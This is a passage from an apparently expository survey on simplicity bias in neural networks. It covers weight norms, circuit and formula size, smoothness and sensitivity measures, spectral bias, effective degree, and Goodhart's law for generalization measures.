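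4. When the whole matrix is in memory, start a fixed simulator of a universal machine, which decodes the program and runs it on the input.

The simulator is the same size for every program. The reading circuit grows with b, the number of rows, but more slowly than k, the number of nonzero entries in the matrix. The norm of the whole network is therefore about n/log<sub>2</sub> n for very long programs, which matches the lower bound from the first half of the proof.

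### How large a program has to be

The theorem describes a limit, and networks approach it slowly. For a program of n = 1,000,000 bits, log<sub>2</sub> n is about 19.9, so the theorem's leading term, n/log<sub>2</sub> n, is about 50,000 nonzero weights. Musat's formulas give a matrix with b = n/(log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>2</sup> rows and k = n/log<sub>2</sub>(b<sup>2</sup>/n) nonzero entries, both rounded up. For this program, b is 2,518 and k is about 375,000. The reading circuit adds about 28,000 weights, so the total is about eight times the leading term, not counting the simulator.

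Part of the excess comes from a generous estimate in the proof. Counting the patterns exactly and using a matrix with about 4,200 rows reduces the total to around 161,000, still more than three times the leading term. With Musat's own formulas, the number of nonzero entries is more than twice the leading term even for a program of a trillion bits.

These totals count weights, but the norm equals the count only if δ = 1. The reading circuit contains many weights of size 1. If δ is 1/16 and we use squares, each of these counts as much as 256 weights of size δ. In the million-bit example, the reading circuit as Musat describes it would then contribute about 5.8 million to N, far more than the program it reads does.

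The theorem is uninformative for functions of seven bits, because the simulator alone needs more weights than a 128-bit table has bits. But a looped network can compute parity on inputs of any length with one fixed set of weights, by keeping a single bit in memory and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. Parity therefore needs no more weights for a million bits than for seven, while the weights needed for a typical random function grow with the size of its table.

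### Limits of the theorem

The minimum norm N(f) does not depend on which weights are used to compute f, but for looped networks it is impossible to compute. A program that computed N(f) would provide a lower bound on K that grows without limit, and no such program can exist. The norm of any one network that computes f is still easy to calculate, and it gives an upper bound on N(f).

The theorem also requires the weights to be a global minimum of the training loss plus a penalty on the norm. Musat proves that such weights compress the data almost as well as the shortest two-part code, if the penalty has the right strength. For a total code length of a million bits, each nonzero weight should count as about 20 bits. The proof does not cover how training reaches the global minimum, and training may well not find it. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, a penalty on description length did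 not lead randomly initialized transformers to the short solution for parity.

The proof does not apply to most networks, because they are not looped. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers cannot run every short program, so its minimum norm can't track K for all functions. Interest in looped language models is growing, which may make the theorem more relevant in practice.

Drawing small weights at random does not always produce functions with short programs, even though feeding coin tosses to a universal machine does. Musat shows this for looped transformers whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows. As the number of weights grows without limit, if the expected number of nonzero weights does too, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network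 produces no output at all. To produce output, some neuron needs both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight that connects it to the output, and a few nonzero weights scattered over an enormous network almost never share a neuron.

Defining a prior directly from the minimum norm does not work either. The natural choice would give each function a probability proportional to β<sup>-N(f)</sup>, for some β greater than 1. But the number of functions with a minimum norm of about N grows roughly like N<sup>N</sup>, faster than β<sup>N</sup> for any β, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

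Musat leaves open whether random networks with infinitely many nonzero weights might still favour short programs. The negative result also doesn't contradict the sampling experiments on ordinary networks, which had a fixed size and always gave an output. But it shows that a function can have a network with a small norm even though the networks that compute it fill almost none of the weight space. Explanations of generalization based on norm and on volume can therefore favour different functions.

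### Norms and circuit size

For networks that are not looped, circuits are a more natural comparison than programs. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and uses each gate once, much as an ordinary network uses each neuron once. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates circuit size to a norm for ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

Jacot's norm differs from the one that weight decay shrinks. A simplified version multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that weight, then adds up the products. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves this sum unchanged, because if a weight becomes 10 times as large, the output responds a tenth as strongly to a change in it. The proofs use a more complicated version, R. One can delete all but roughly (R/ε)<sup>2</sup> connections while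 changing the output by no more than ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original network is.

A ResNet with a small R therefore has a small circuit that approximates it. Jacot also proves a result in the other direction, by combining small circuits for f into a ResNet with a small R. But translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing R only guarantees finding one with at most a million.

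For larger inputs, this is still precise enough to separate parity from a random function. Parity on 20 bits needs 19 XOR gates, or 76 gates if we build each XOR from AND, OR and NOT. The square of 76 is 5,776, and a counting argument shows that nearly all functions of 20 bits need more than 30,000 gates. But the bounds also contain unspecified constants, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

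Jacot's norm depends on smoothness as well as circuit size. Both bounds include a term for how abruptly the function changes. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, needs only a tiny circuit but has an infinite norm.

The most original part of Jacot's argument concerns functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Circuit size is much better behaved than usual for these functions, in that computing their sum takes only slightly more gates than computing them separately, even at high accuracy. This makes the set of functions with a given circuit size nearly convex, with almost no dents or holes. Gradient descent reliably solves convex problems, whereas finding the smallest circuit normally seems to require trying almost every circuit. Jacot hopes this will eventually explain how training can find small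 circuits, but there is no proof yet that gradient descent minimizes R, even approximately.

### Norms and logical formulas

In a much simpler kind of network, the minimum norm is exactly the length of a logical formula. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies these networks, and *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the details. The networks have two layers of weights and take bits as inputs. Each weight in the first layer is -1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron's weights determine its bias, so that the neuron outputs 1 if every input with weight 1 is 1 and every input with weight -1 is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The second layer outputs 1 if any hidden neuron does.

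Each hidden neuron is therefore an AND of some inputs and negated inputs, and the network is an OR of these terms. Logicians call such a formula a disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The XOR network from the start of this section is an example, with the formula

(x<sub>1</sub> AND NOT x<sub>2</sub>) OR (NOT x<sub>1</sub> AND x<sub>2</sub>).

Each appearance of a variable in the formula, called a literal, corresponds to one nonzero weight in the first layer, so XOR has four such weights. The sum of the squared first-layer weights equals the number of literals. The smallest such sum among all networks that compute a function is the length of the function's shortest DNF, which Mingard calls the DNF complexity. The network may also negate its final output, so that a function and its opposite are equally complex.

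The constant function has a DNF complexity of 0. Parity on seven bits needs 64 terms with 448 literals in total, because no two inputs with output 1 are neighbours that could share a shorter term. No function of seven bits needs more literals. A random function is simpler than parity by this measure. About half of its outputs are 1, and nearly every input with output 1 has a neighbour with output 1. The two can share a term of six literals, so a random function usually needs at most about 384 literals.

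Weight decay should therefore favour functions with short formulas. Mingard estimates that a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of learning a function by e<sup>-λK</sup>, where K here is the DNF complexity. The estimate assumes that the smallest network for each function accounts for most of that function's probability. This requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh the far greater number of large networks.

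Mingard tested the effect on functions of seven bits that compute the parity of only the first k bits. The shortest formula for such a function has k × 2<sup>k-1</sup> literals, or 32 for k = 4. Gradient descent does not work directly with weights limited to three values, so Mingard used a random search that proposes changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them. Weight decay improved accuracy on new inputs for every k up to 4. For k = 4, the trained network reached the shortest formula exactly, with eight terms of four literals. For k = 6 and k = 7, the networks trained without weight decay never did better than chance, and adding weight decay did not fix this.

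For parity on all the bits, more training data even made the results worse. An example with four bits shows why. The 16 outputs of parity in counting order are 0110100110010110. Suppose a learner sees the first eight and chooses the shortest formula that fits them. The first bit is always 0 there, so the formula ignores it and computes parity on the other three bits. It then predicts 01101001 for the remaining eight outputs, which are actually 10010110, and gets every one wrong. After seeing only the first four outputs, the same learner would get a third of the remaining 12 right. A preference for short formulas is harmful here because the shortest formula that fits part of the data leaves out at least one bit that matters.

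These networks are unusual, as Mingard acknowledges. In an ordinary network the biases are free, and this makes a large difference for parity. If s is the number of 1s in the input, parity on seven bits is

ReLU(s) - 2 ReLU(s - 1) + 2 ReLU(s - 2) - ... + 2 ReLU(s - 6).

This is a zigzag in s, and a network with two layers of weights can compute it with seven hidden neurons instead of 64.

### The cost of parity in different networks

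A deeper network can chain copies of the XOR network, each with six weights of size 1, if inputs can skip layers. Six copies compute parity on seven bits. For each type of network, the table gives the sum of the squared weights, without biases, of a network that computes parity:

| Network | 7 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, biases fixed as in a DNF | 512 | 11,010,048 |
| Two layers, free biases | 74 | 477 |
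| Deep, chained XOR | 36 | 114 |
| Looped | a constant | the same constant |

The first row gives the smallest possible value, including the second layer. The next two rows give upper limits, because better weights might produce smaller values.

With the fixed biases, parity incurs the largest weight penalty of any function, so weight decay pushes a network away from it. With free biases or more layers, the penalty grows only moderately with the number of bits, and in a looped network it does not grow at all. Every row penalizes weights by the same rule, so whether parity counts as simple depends on what the architecture lets the network reuse: a sum over the inputs, the result of an earlier XOR gate, or the same instructions at every step.

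## Is a smooth function a simple one?

A function is smooth if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output. Smoothness is a property of the function, not of the weights, and researchers can estimate it for large networks. Some measures of it predict generalization on images well. But a smooth function doesn't always have a short description, and some very smooth functions take millions of bits to describe. Conversely, parity has a tiny program but is the least smooth function of seven bits.

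### Measures of smoothness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For a function of one number, it is the steepest slope on the graph. For neural networks, researchers can usually calculate only a loose upper bound, such as the product of the layers' spectral norms.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) proposed an average instead of a maximum in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. The geometric complexity of a function f on the data points x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub> is

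(1/n) × the sum of |∇f(x<sub>i</sub>)|<sup>2</sup> over all the data points,

where the gradient ∇f collects the slopes of f in every input direction. For a classifier, f stands for the raw scores, and the slopes of all the scores count. A constant function has a geometric complexity of 0, and the line f(x) = ax + b has a<sup>2</sup>. If three of ten data points are positive, a single ReLU has a geometric complexity of 0.3, while its Lipschitz constant is 1. A narrow spike between two data points increases the Lipschitz constant but leaves the geometric complexity unchanged.

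A third measure splits the function into sine waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by amplitude. For example, sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(18πx) has waves of frequency 1 and 9, the second with half the amplitude, so its average frequency is (1 + 4.5)/1.5, or about 3.7. The function sin(2πkx), which has k cycles between 0 and 1, has a frequency of k, a Lipschitz constant of 2πk and, on evenly spread data, a geometric complexity of about 2π<sup>2</sup>k<sup>2</sup>.

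Functions of bits have no slopes, so we count flips. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The table gives the values for several functions of seven bits:

| Function | Lowest sensitivity | Highest | Average |
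|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority (1 if at least four bits are 1) | 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Random | usually 0 or 1 | usually 6 or 7 | about 3.5 |
| Parity | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Functions of bits also have frequencies. If we write the bits as 1 and -1 instead of 0 and 1, every function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the number of bits in a product acts as its frequency. For instance, the majority of three bits is (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> - x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>)/2. If we square each weight, multiply it by the number of bits in its product and add up the results, we get 3 × 1/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, which is the majority function's average sensitivity. Parity is the product of all the bits, so it has the highest possible frequency.

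### Smoothness and program length

Average sensitivity, like DNF complexity, ranks parity as more complex than a random function, but parity's Kolmogorov complexity is close to that of the constant function.

A smooth function can also have high Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose we add up ten sine waves with frequencies from 1 to 10, and give each a random amplitude between -0.01 and 0.01, specified to 100 binary digits. The slope of this curve never exceeds 3.5, but an exact description almost certainly takes about 1,000 bits. If we allow an error of 0.001, though, seven bits per amplitude are enough, or 70 in total.

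Allowing an error shortens the description less when there are more input dimensions. Suppose we divide a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into cells with sides of 0.2, which gives 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million cells. We toss a coin for each cell and put a cone-shaped hill at its centre for heads, 0.1 high and with a slope of 1, or a dip of the same shape for tails. The Lipschitz constant of this function is only 1, but we can recover every toss from any function that stays within 0.09 of it, so even an approximate description takes about 9.8 million bits. In one dimension, the same construction has only five cells. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so a limit on smoothness alone still allows an enormous number of functions.

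Dherin and colleagues suggest a possible link between geometric complexity and Kolmogorov complexity. In one dimension, the smoothest way to fit a set of points is to join them with straight lines, and describing this function takes no information beyond the points. But the points may follow a rule that is much shorter than a list of them, as in the earlier example of the evenly spaced zigzag.

### Low frequencies first

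Neural networks tend to learn the smooth part of a pattern before the finer detail, a tendency that Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, they trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) notes that Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently found the same pattern and called it the frequency principle.

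The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights. Under this approximation, the error splits into components that shrink exponentially and independently, and the low-frequency components shrink fastest. Suppose a low-frequency component shrinks at a rate of 1 and a high-frequency one at a rate of 0.01. After five units of time, 0.7% of the low-frequency error and 95% of the high-frequency error remain.

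This order matters for generalization if training stops before the network learns the high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues added noise to the target values for images of handwritten digits. When the noise had a high frequency, the error on new images was lowest early in training, after the network had learned the true pattern but before it had fitted the noise. Low-frequency noise did more harm, because the network learned it along with the pattern.

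Spectral bias depends on the training method as well as the network. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes it to optimizers that use only the gradient and reduces it with one that also uses the curvature of the loss. Reducing the bias is useful because many scientific applications need the high frequencies, as *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes.

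Rahaman and colleagues also found a sign that training is only part of the explanation. When they randomly changed the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies in its output deteriorated much sooner than the low ones. This suggests that the weights that produce high frequencies fill only a small volume of weight space.

### Untrained networks

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied untrained networks. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs and evaluated each network on a grid, which turns its function into a greyscale image. They then measured the image's average frequency, its Lempel-Ziv complexity and the average degree of the polynomials needed to approximate it.

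Nearly all the ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose steeply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Adding each layer's input to its output kept the frequency low with every activation, while multiplying neurons' outputs together raised it. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

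The researchers also built a network that isn't biased towards any frequency, by summing sine waves with random amplitudes. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards simple functions. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone doesn't make a network generalize.

The untrained network's preference also affected what trained networks learned. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether their sum modulo M was at most M/2. The answer alternates more often as M gets smaller. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but it generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations generalized on all three versions once the researchers scaled up the inputs to the activations, which shifts the untrained network towards higher frequencies.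 The best scale was larger for the harder versions.

Some activations failed at every scale, so having the right level of complexity is not enough. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures fully captures a network's inductive bias. The three measures were closely correlated, but only on functions that random networks typically compute, which is weak evidence about how the measures would rank an unusual function such as parity.

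### Sensitivity in transformers

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer of fixed size with random weights almost surely has inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large input length. No single flip of such an input changes the transformer's answer. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume, and parity has zero probability under the prior over functions.

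The greater number of functions with low sensitivity doesn't fully explain this bias. In a uniformly random function of N bits, each of the 2<sup>N</sup> inputs has sensitivity zero with probability 2<sup>-N</sup>, so there is one such input on average. For large N, the chance of at least one is about 63%, compared with 100% for a random transformer.

The theorem also excludes the function that returns the first bit of its input, because its sensitivity is 1 everywhere. This function has a tiny program and a low average sensitivity, so neither measure explains why it should have zero volume. The theorem excludes any function with too few inputs of sensitivity zero, however low its average sensitivity.

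This difference between the theorem and average sensitivity mattered less in experiments. Transformers trained by Kövér and colleagues learned the first-bit function and majority at moderate lengths, but not parity. All three have short programs, so sensitivity explains the results much better than program length does. The theorem can't explain why parity is harder than the first bit, because it excludes both functions and applies only to long enough inputs.

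### When the bias hurts

If a preference for smooth functions comes from the activation function, a different activation might suit some tasks better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the activation in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a follow-up to *Neural Redshift*. The algorithm represented the activation as a curve through about 50 adjustable points, trained networks with it, and adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. To measure how complex the functions the networks learned were, the researchers moved in a straight line from one training input to another and added up all the changes in the output along the way.

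On standard image classification tasks, the new activations were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already in wide use. The results were different for other tasks:

- When networks had to output the class number of the same images as a quantity, the new activations improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
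- On 16 datasets in table form, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. The new activations closed the gap.
- On modular addition, networks with a new activation generalized about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.
- One activation designed for 22 arithmetic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5% on them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

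Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks works very well on average and is nearly optimal for image classification, but that other biases suit some tasks better. The evidence for images is convincing, because the search could have settled on something very different and that freedom brought almost no improvement. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Modular addition is periodic and the activations found for it resemble sine waves, so these networks may have improved because they had the right pattern built in rather than because of a general bias toward complexity.

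### Steepness and complexity

Geometric complexity often falls when a network's accuracy on new data rises. Dherin and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered geometric complexity and improved test accuracy. As they made the network wider, its test error fell, rose and then fell again. Geometric complexity followed the same pattern, unlike the number of weights, which kept rising.

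However, geometric complexity doesn't distinguish a steep function from a complicated one. The straight line 10x has a geometric complexity of 100, about five times that of a full sine wave between 0 and 1. Doubling all of a classifier's scores quadruples the geometric complexity without changing any predicted class. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) makes the same objection to measures that add up changes in the output, such as the one in Teney and colleagues' follow-up.

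Chang and colleagues instead divide a network's sensitivity to coarse patterns in images by its sensitivity to fine detail. They measure each sensitivity by gradually blending one image into another, changing only the coarse patterns or only the fine detail. In one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as they made the activations smoother, while the older measure, the sum of output changes, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The ratio detected a change that the older measure missed, but we have no independent measure of how simple these networks are.

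### Effective degree

The polynomial measure of Zhang and colleagues, called effective degree, also uses straight paths between data points:

1. Choose two data points at random, and evaluate the network at a number of blends of the two.
2. Fit a polynomial to the outputs along this path. It is a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set with one polynomial T<sub>k</sub> of each degree k.
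3. Multiply the absolute value of each weight c<sub>k</sub> by its degree k, and add up the results. A normalized version divides this sum by the sum of the absolute weights.
4. Average over many pairs of data points.

If t runs from -1 to 1 along the path, the straight line t is T<sub>1</sub> and has an effective degree of 1. The cube t<sup>3</sup> is (3T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>3</sub>)/4, so its effective degree is (3 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The parabola t<sup>2</sup> is (T<sub>0</sub> + T<sub>2</sub>)/2, so it has the same effective degree as the line, even though its ordinary degree is 2. The unnormalized version doubles when the outputs double, so Zhang and colleagues apply it to probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

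For functions of bits, the effective degree also depends on the network's output between the bit values. If we write the bits as 1 and -1, a network could compute parity by multiplying them. Along the straight path from all -1s to all 1s, where every input equals t, its output is t<sup>7</sup>, which has an effective degree of 2.2. A network that computes parity as a zigzag in the number of 1s goes up and down seven times along the same path, and its effective degree is more than 10 if its output also runs from -1 to 1. The two networks agree on all 128 inputs, so parity has no single effective degree, and neither does a random function. The constant function has an effective degree of 0 if the output stays constant between the inputs.

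A blend of two images is at least a possible input. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. The effective degree correlated with the generalization gap at 0.94. The L2 norm of the weights correlated negatively with the gap, so networks with larger weights tended to generalize better. The 0.94 correlation is one of the best results for any simplicity measure, but the researchers reported the better of two versions of the measure, and the networks differed only in three training settings. Effective degree also correlated positively with the gap for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

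Effective degree was also tested on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. A small transformer learned division modulo 97 from 30% of the possible examples. Its effective degree rose while it memorized, peaked around when it began to generalize, and then fell. Its weight norm rose throughout.

A solution to modular division can be smooth, even though the answers jump around when the numbers are in their usual order. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97. If the network places these numbers around a circle in the order of their exponents, division becomes subtraction of angles, which is smooth. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether their transformer does this, though other networks trained on modular arithmetic do represent numbers as angles.

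### Training for a low effective degree

Because the effective degree is differentiable, Zhang and colleagues could add it to the loss as a penalty. In classification tasks, they replaced the network's outputs at the two ends of each path with the correct labels. The table gives the results on new data in percent. For CLIP, it gives the average over five collections of images that differ from the training data:

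| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 87.80 | 90.82 |
| ImageNet, original training recipe | 71.37 | 72.76 |
| ImageNet, stronger recipe | 74.42 | 75.01 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), shifted images | 53.69 | 55.29 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 70.28 | 71.12 |

The penalty also helped agents play new levels of four video games. The gains on text were small compared with the variation between runs. The version of the penalty that needs less compute increased training time by 60% to 100%.

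On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 90.00% when the researchers used the network's own outputs, rather than the labels, at the ends of the paths, so most of the gain doesn't come from the labels. Penalizing the gradient, and so in effect geometric complexity, gave 87.81%, no better than ordinary training. Dherin and colleagues saw gains from such a penalty, but with other networks. Reducing the bends in a function may therefore be more useful than reducing its slopes, at least for this transformer.

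The choice of paths was essential for training. When Zhang and colleagues used images of random pixels as endpoints, the correlation with the generalization gap was only slightly weaker, but training with a penalty on those paths gave 87.31%, slightly less than with no penalty. A network can be smoother between random images without being smoother between photographs, so the two kinds of path can give similar rankings until training optimizes one of them.

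The penalty also failed in a test where each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either part was enough to determine the label. With or without the penalty, the network relied on the digit. When the researchers randomized the digits, accuracy fell to about 48%, close to chance.

### Images, arithmetic and ciphers

Smoothness helps a learner when similar inputs usually have the same label. On seven bits, we can calculate how much it helps. Suppose a learner predicts the output for a new input by copying the output of a random neighbour, one flip away. For a function with an average sensitivity of s, it is right with a probability of 1 - s/7:

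| Function | Accuracy of copying a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Constant | 100% |
| First bit | 86% |
| Majority | 69% |
| Random | 50% |
| Parity | 0% |

Photographs are more like the functions at the top of the table. A slightly brighter or blurrier photograph of a truck is still a photograph of a truck, and Teney and colleagues point out that similar images seldom have different labels. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that natural data typically have most of their energy in low frequencies. Smoothness predicts generalization on images because images have these properties, so we shouldn't expect the same correlation for other kinds of data.

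Even for images, the best amount of smoothness depends on the goal. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a stronger preference for coarse patterns went with better accuracy on images from new sources, while a weaker one went with more resistance to direct adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake. A smooth function should resist tiny changes, but they measure the preference as a ratio of two sensitivities, so a network can have a high ratio while being very sensitive overall.

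In arithmetic, smoothness varies from digit to digit. Adding 1 to one of the numbers in a sum always changes the last digit of the answer but changes the hundreds digit only about once in 100 cases. A learner that prefers smooth functions should therefore learn the leading digits more easily, although a short program computes all of them. Smoothness is even less suited to program code, where replacing "<" with ">" can reverse what a program does, while renaming a variable throughout changes many characters and has no effect.

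Cryptographic functions are designed not to be smooth. A good hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, has a short program, but flipping one input bit changes each output bit with a probability of about one half. Its average sensitivity is therefore about as high as a random function's. Here sensitivity is a better guide to learning than Kolmogorov complexity, because no practical learner should be able to predict the output for new inputs. For parity, however, sensitivity overstates the difficulty of learning. Flipping any input bit always flips the output, so a learner can predict the output correctly by reversing that of a neighbouring input.

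Language models work well on text and code, where changing a single symbol can change the meaning. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity describes these models poorly, partly because the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence. Teney and colleagues suggest that the first layer may help explain why the models work well on such data. It assigns each token its own learned list of numbers, so two symbols that look alike can have very different lists. The later layers can then compute a smooth function of these numbers, even if the function from text to output isn't smooth.

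## Does a simplicity measure still work once it is optimized?

A simplicity measure that works for comparing networks may fail when networks are trained to score well on it. For example, the effective degree along paths between images of random pixels predicted generalization well, but penalizing it did not improve accuracy. Economists call this kind of problem Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law

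The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In each, someone can measure only a proxy for their goal and pushes that proxy towards extreme values. The paper does not discuss simplicity. This section extends its idea by treating a simplicity measure as the proxy and generalization as the goal. No established theory of simplicity supports this extension, but three of the paper's categories have clear counterparts among simplicity measures.

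In the regressional form, which affects every imperfect measure, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a good score also selects for errors that improve the score. Suppose the true complexities of 1,000 networks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 bits, and our estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The network with the lowest estimate is still a good choice, but less good than it looks. Its estimate will typically be about 46 bits below the average, while its true complexity will be only about 23 bits below.

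In the extremal form, the relationship between proxy and goal changes outside the range in which people observed it. For example, shrinking a network's weights slightly through weight decay often improves accuracy on new data. But the norm is smallest when all the weights are zero, and the network then computes a constant function whatever the training data.

The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with support vector machines. These separate two classes by finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. With a single input and examples at 2 and -2, the smallest weight is 0.5. If there are also examples at 0.1 and -0.1, it is 10. The norm is larger in the second case because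 some examples lie close to the boundary between the classes, so theorists can use it to bound the error. But dividing the weight of 10 by 20 after training reduces the norm to 0.5, the same as in the easier problem, without moving the boundary or changing the error. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can also change the norm without changing the error.

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category, the adversarial one, involves another agent who exploits the proxy for its own ends.

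### When the proxy has large errors

Over-optimizing a proxy can be merely useless or actively harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the difference depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They write M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the error. They then study the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring candidates as the selection becomes stricter:

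- If G and ξ both follow bell curves, the correlation falls towards zero, but so slowly that stricter selection keeps helping in practice.
- If G is limited to a fixed range and ξ has an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops making any difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.
- If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, the correlation becomes negative, and stricter selection lowers G. This is the strong form.

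Selecting more strictly on a flawed measure can give worse results. Suppose the quality of 10,000 networks is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a measure scores all but ten of them exactly. Those ten get enormous scores regardless of their quality. The 100 networks with the highest scores have an average quality of 0.95. The top ten are the networks with the wrong scores, and their average quality is 0.5, no better than a random choice.

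Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the goal can fail under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors are heavy-tailed, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ<sup>2</sup> - 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. This share is about half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of at least 0.99995. The correlation of 0.94 between effective degree and the generalization gap would give a share of 36% if effective degree had heavy-tailed errors.

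These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, in which case strict selection can at worst bring G back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case in which G falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) also finds the strong form when the largest errors tend to occur with low values of G. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimization can remain useful however far it goes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the benign case.

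Nobody seems to have measured these tails for simplicity measures. Heavy tails are plausible for some weight norms, though, because those norms differ by many orders of magnitude between equally accurate networks, while test error can only lie between 0% and 100%.

### Correlation across many networks

We can test a simplicity measure by checking whether it correlates with generalization across many networks, whether it is stable under harmless changes to training, and whether minimizing it improves generalization. A measure can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

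Yiding Jiang and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2019, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image networks, varied seven training settings (such as batch size, depth and optimizer), and calculated about 40 measures for each network. They scored each measure by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the one with the higher measured complexity also had the larger generalization gap. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, runs from -1 to 1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0.

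A measure may score well only because some training setting affects both the measure and the gap. For example, a measure that perfectly records a network's depth, and is otherwise random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. This lowers the depth measure's score to 0.11. Many norms correlated negatively with the gap, and the product of the spectral norms did so very strongly.

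Measures of sharpness did best overall. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values, and a network is flat if the loss rises slowly. Flatness is a kind of simplicity because rounding the weights of a flat network raises the loss only a little, so fewer bits are enough to describe them.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging in 2020, because an average can hide complete failures. A measure that ranks 90% of pairs correctly in nine settings and none in a tenth still averages 81%. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks and scored each measure by its worst setting. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change in the settings. Most measures predicted well when the amount of training data changed. All were unreliable when width or depth changed, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked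 in a large share of cases. Norms did better than the other measures when the learning rate changed.

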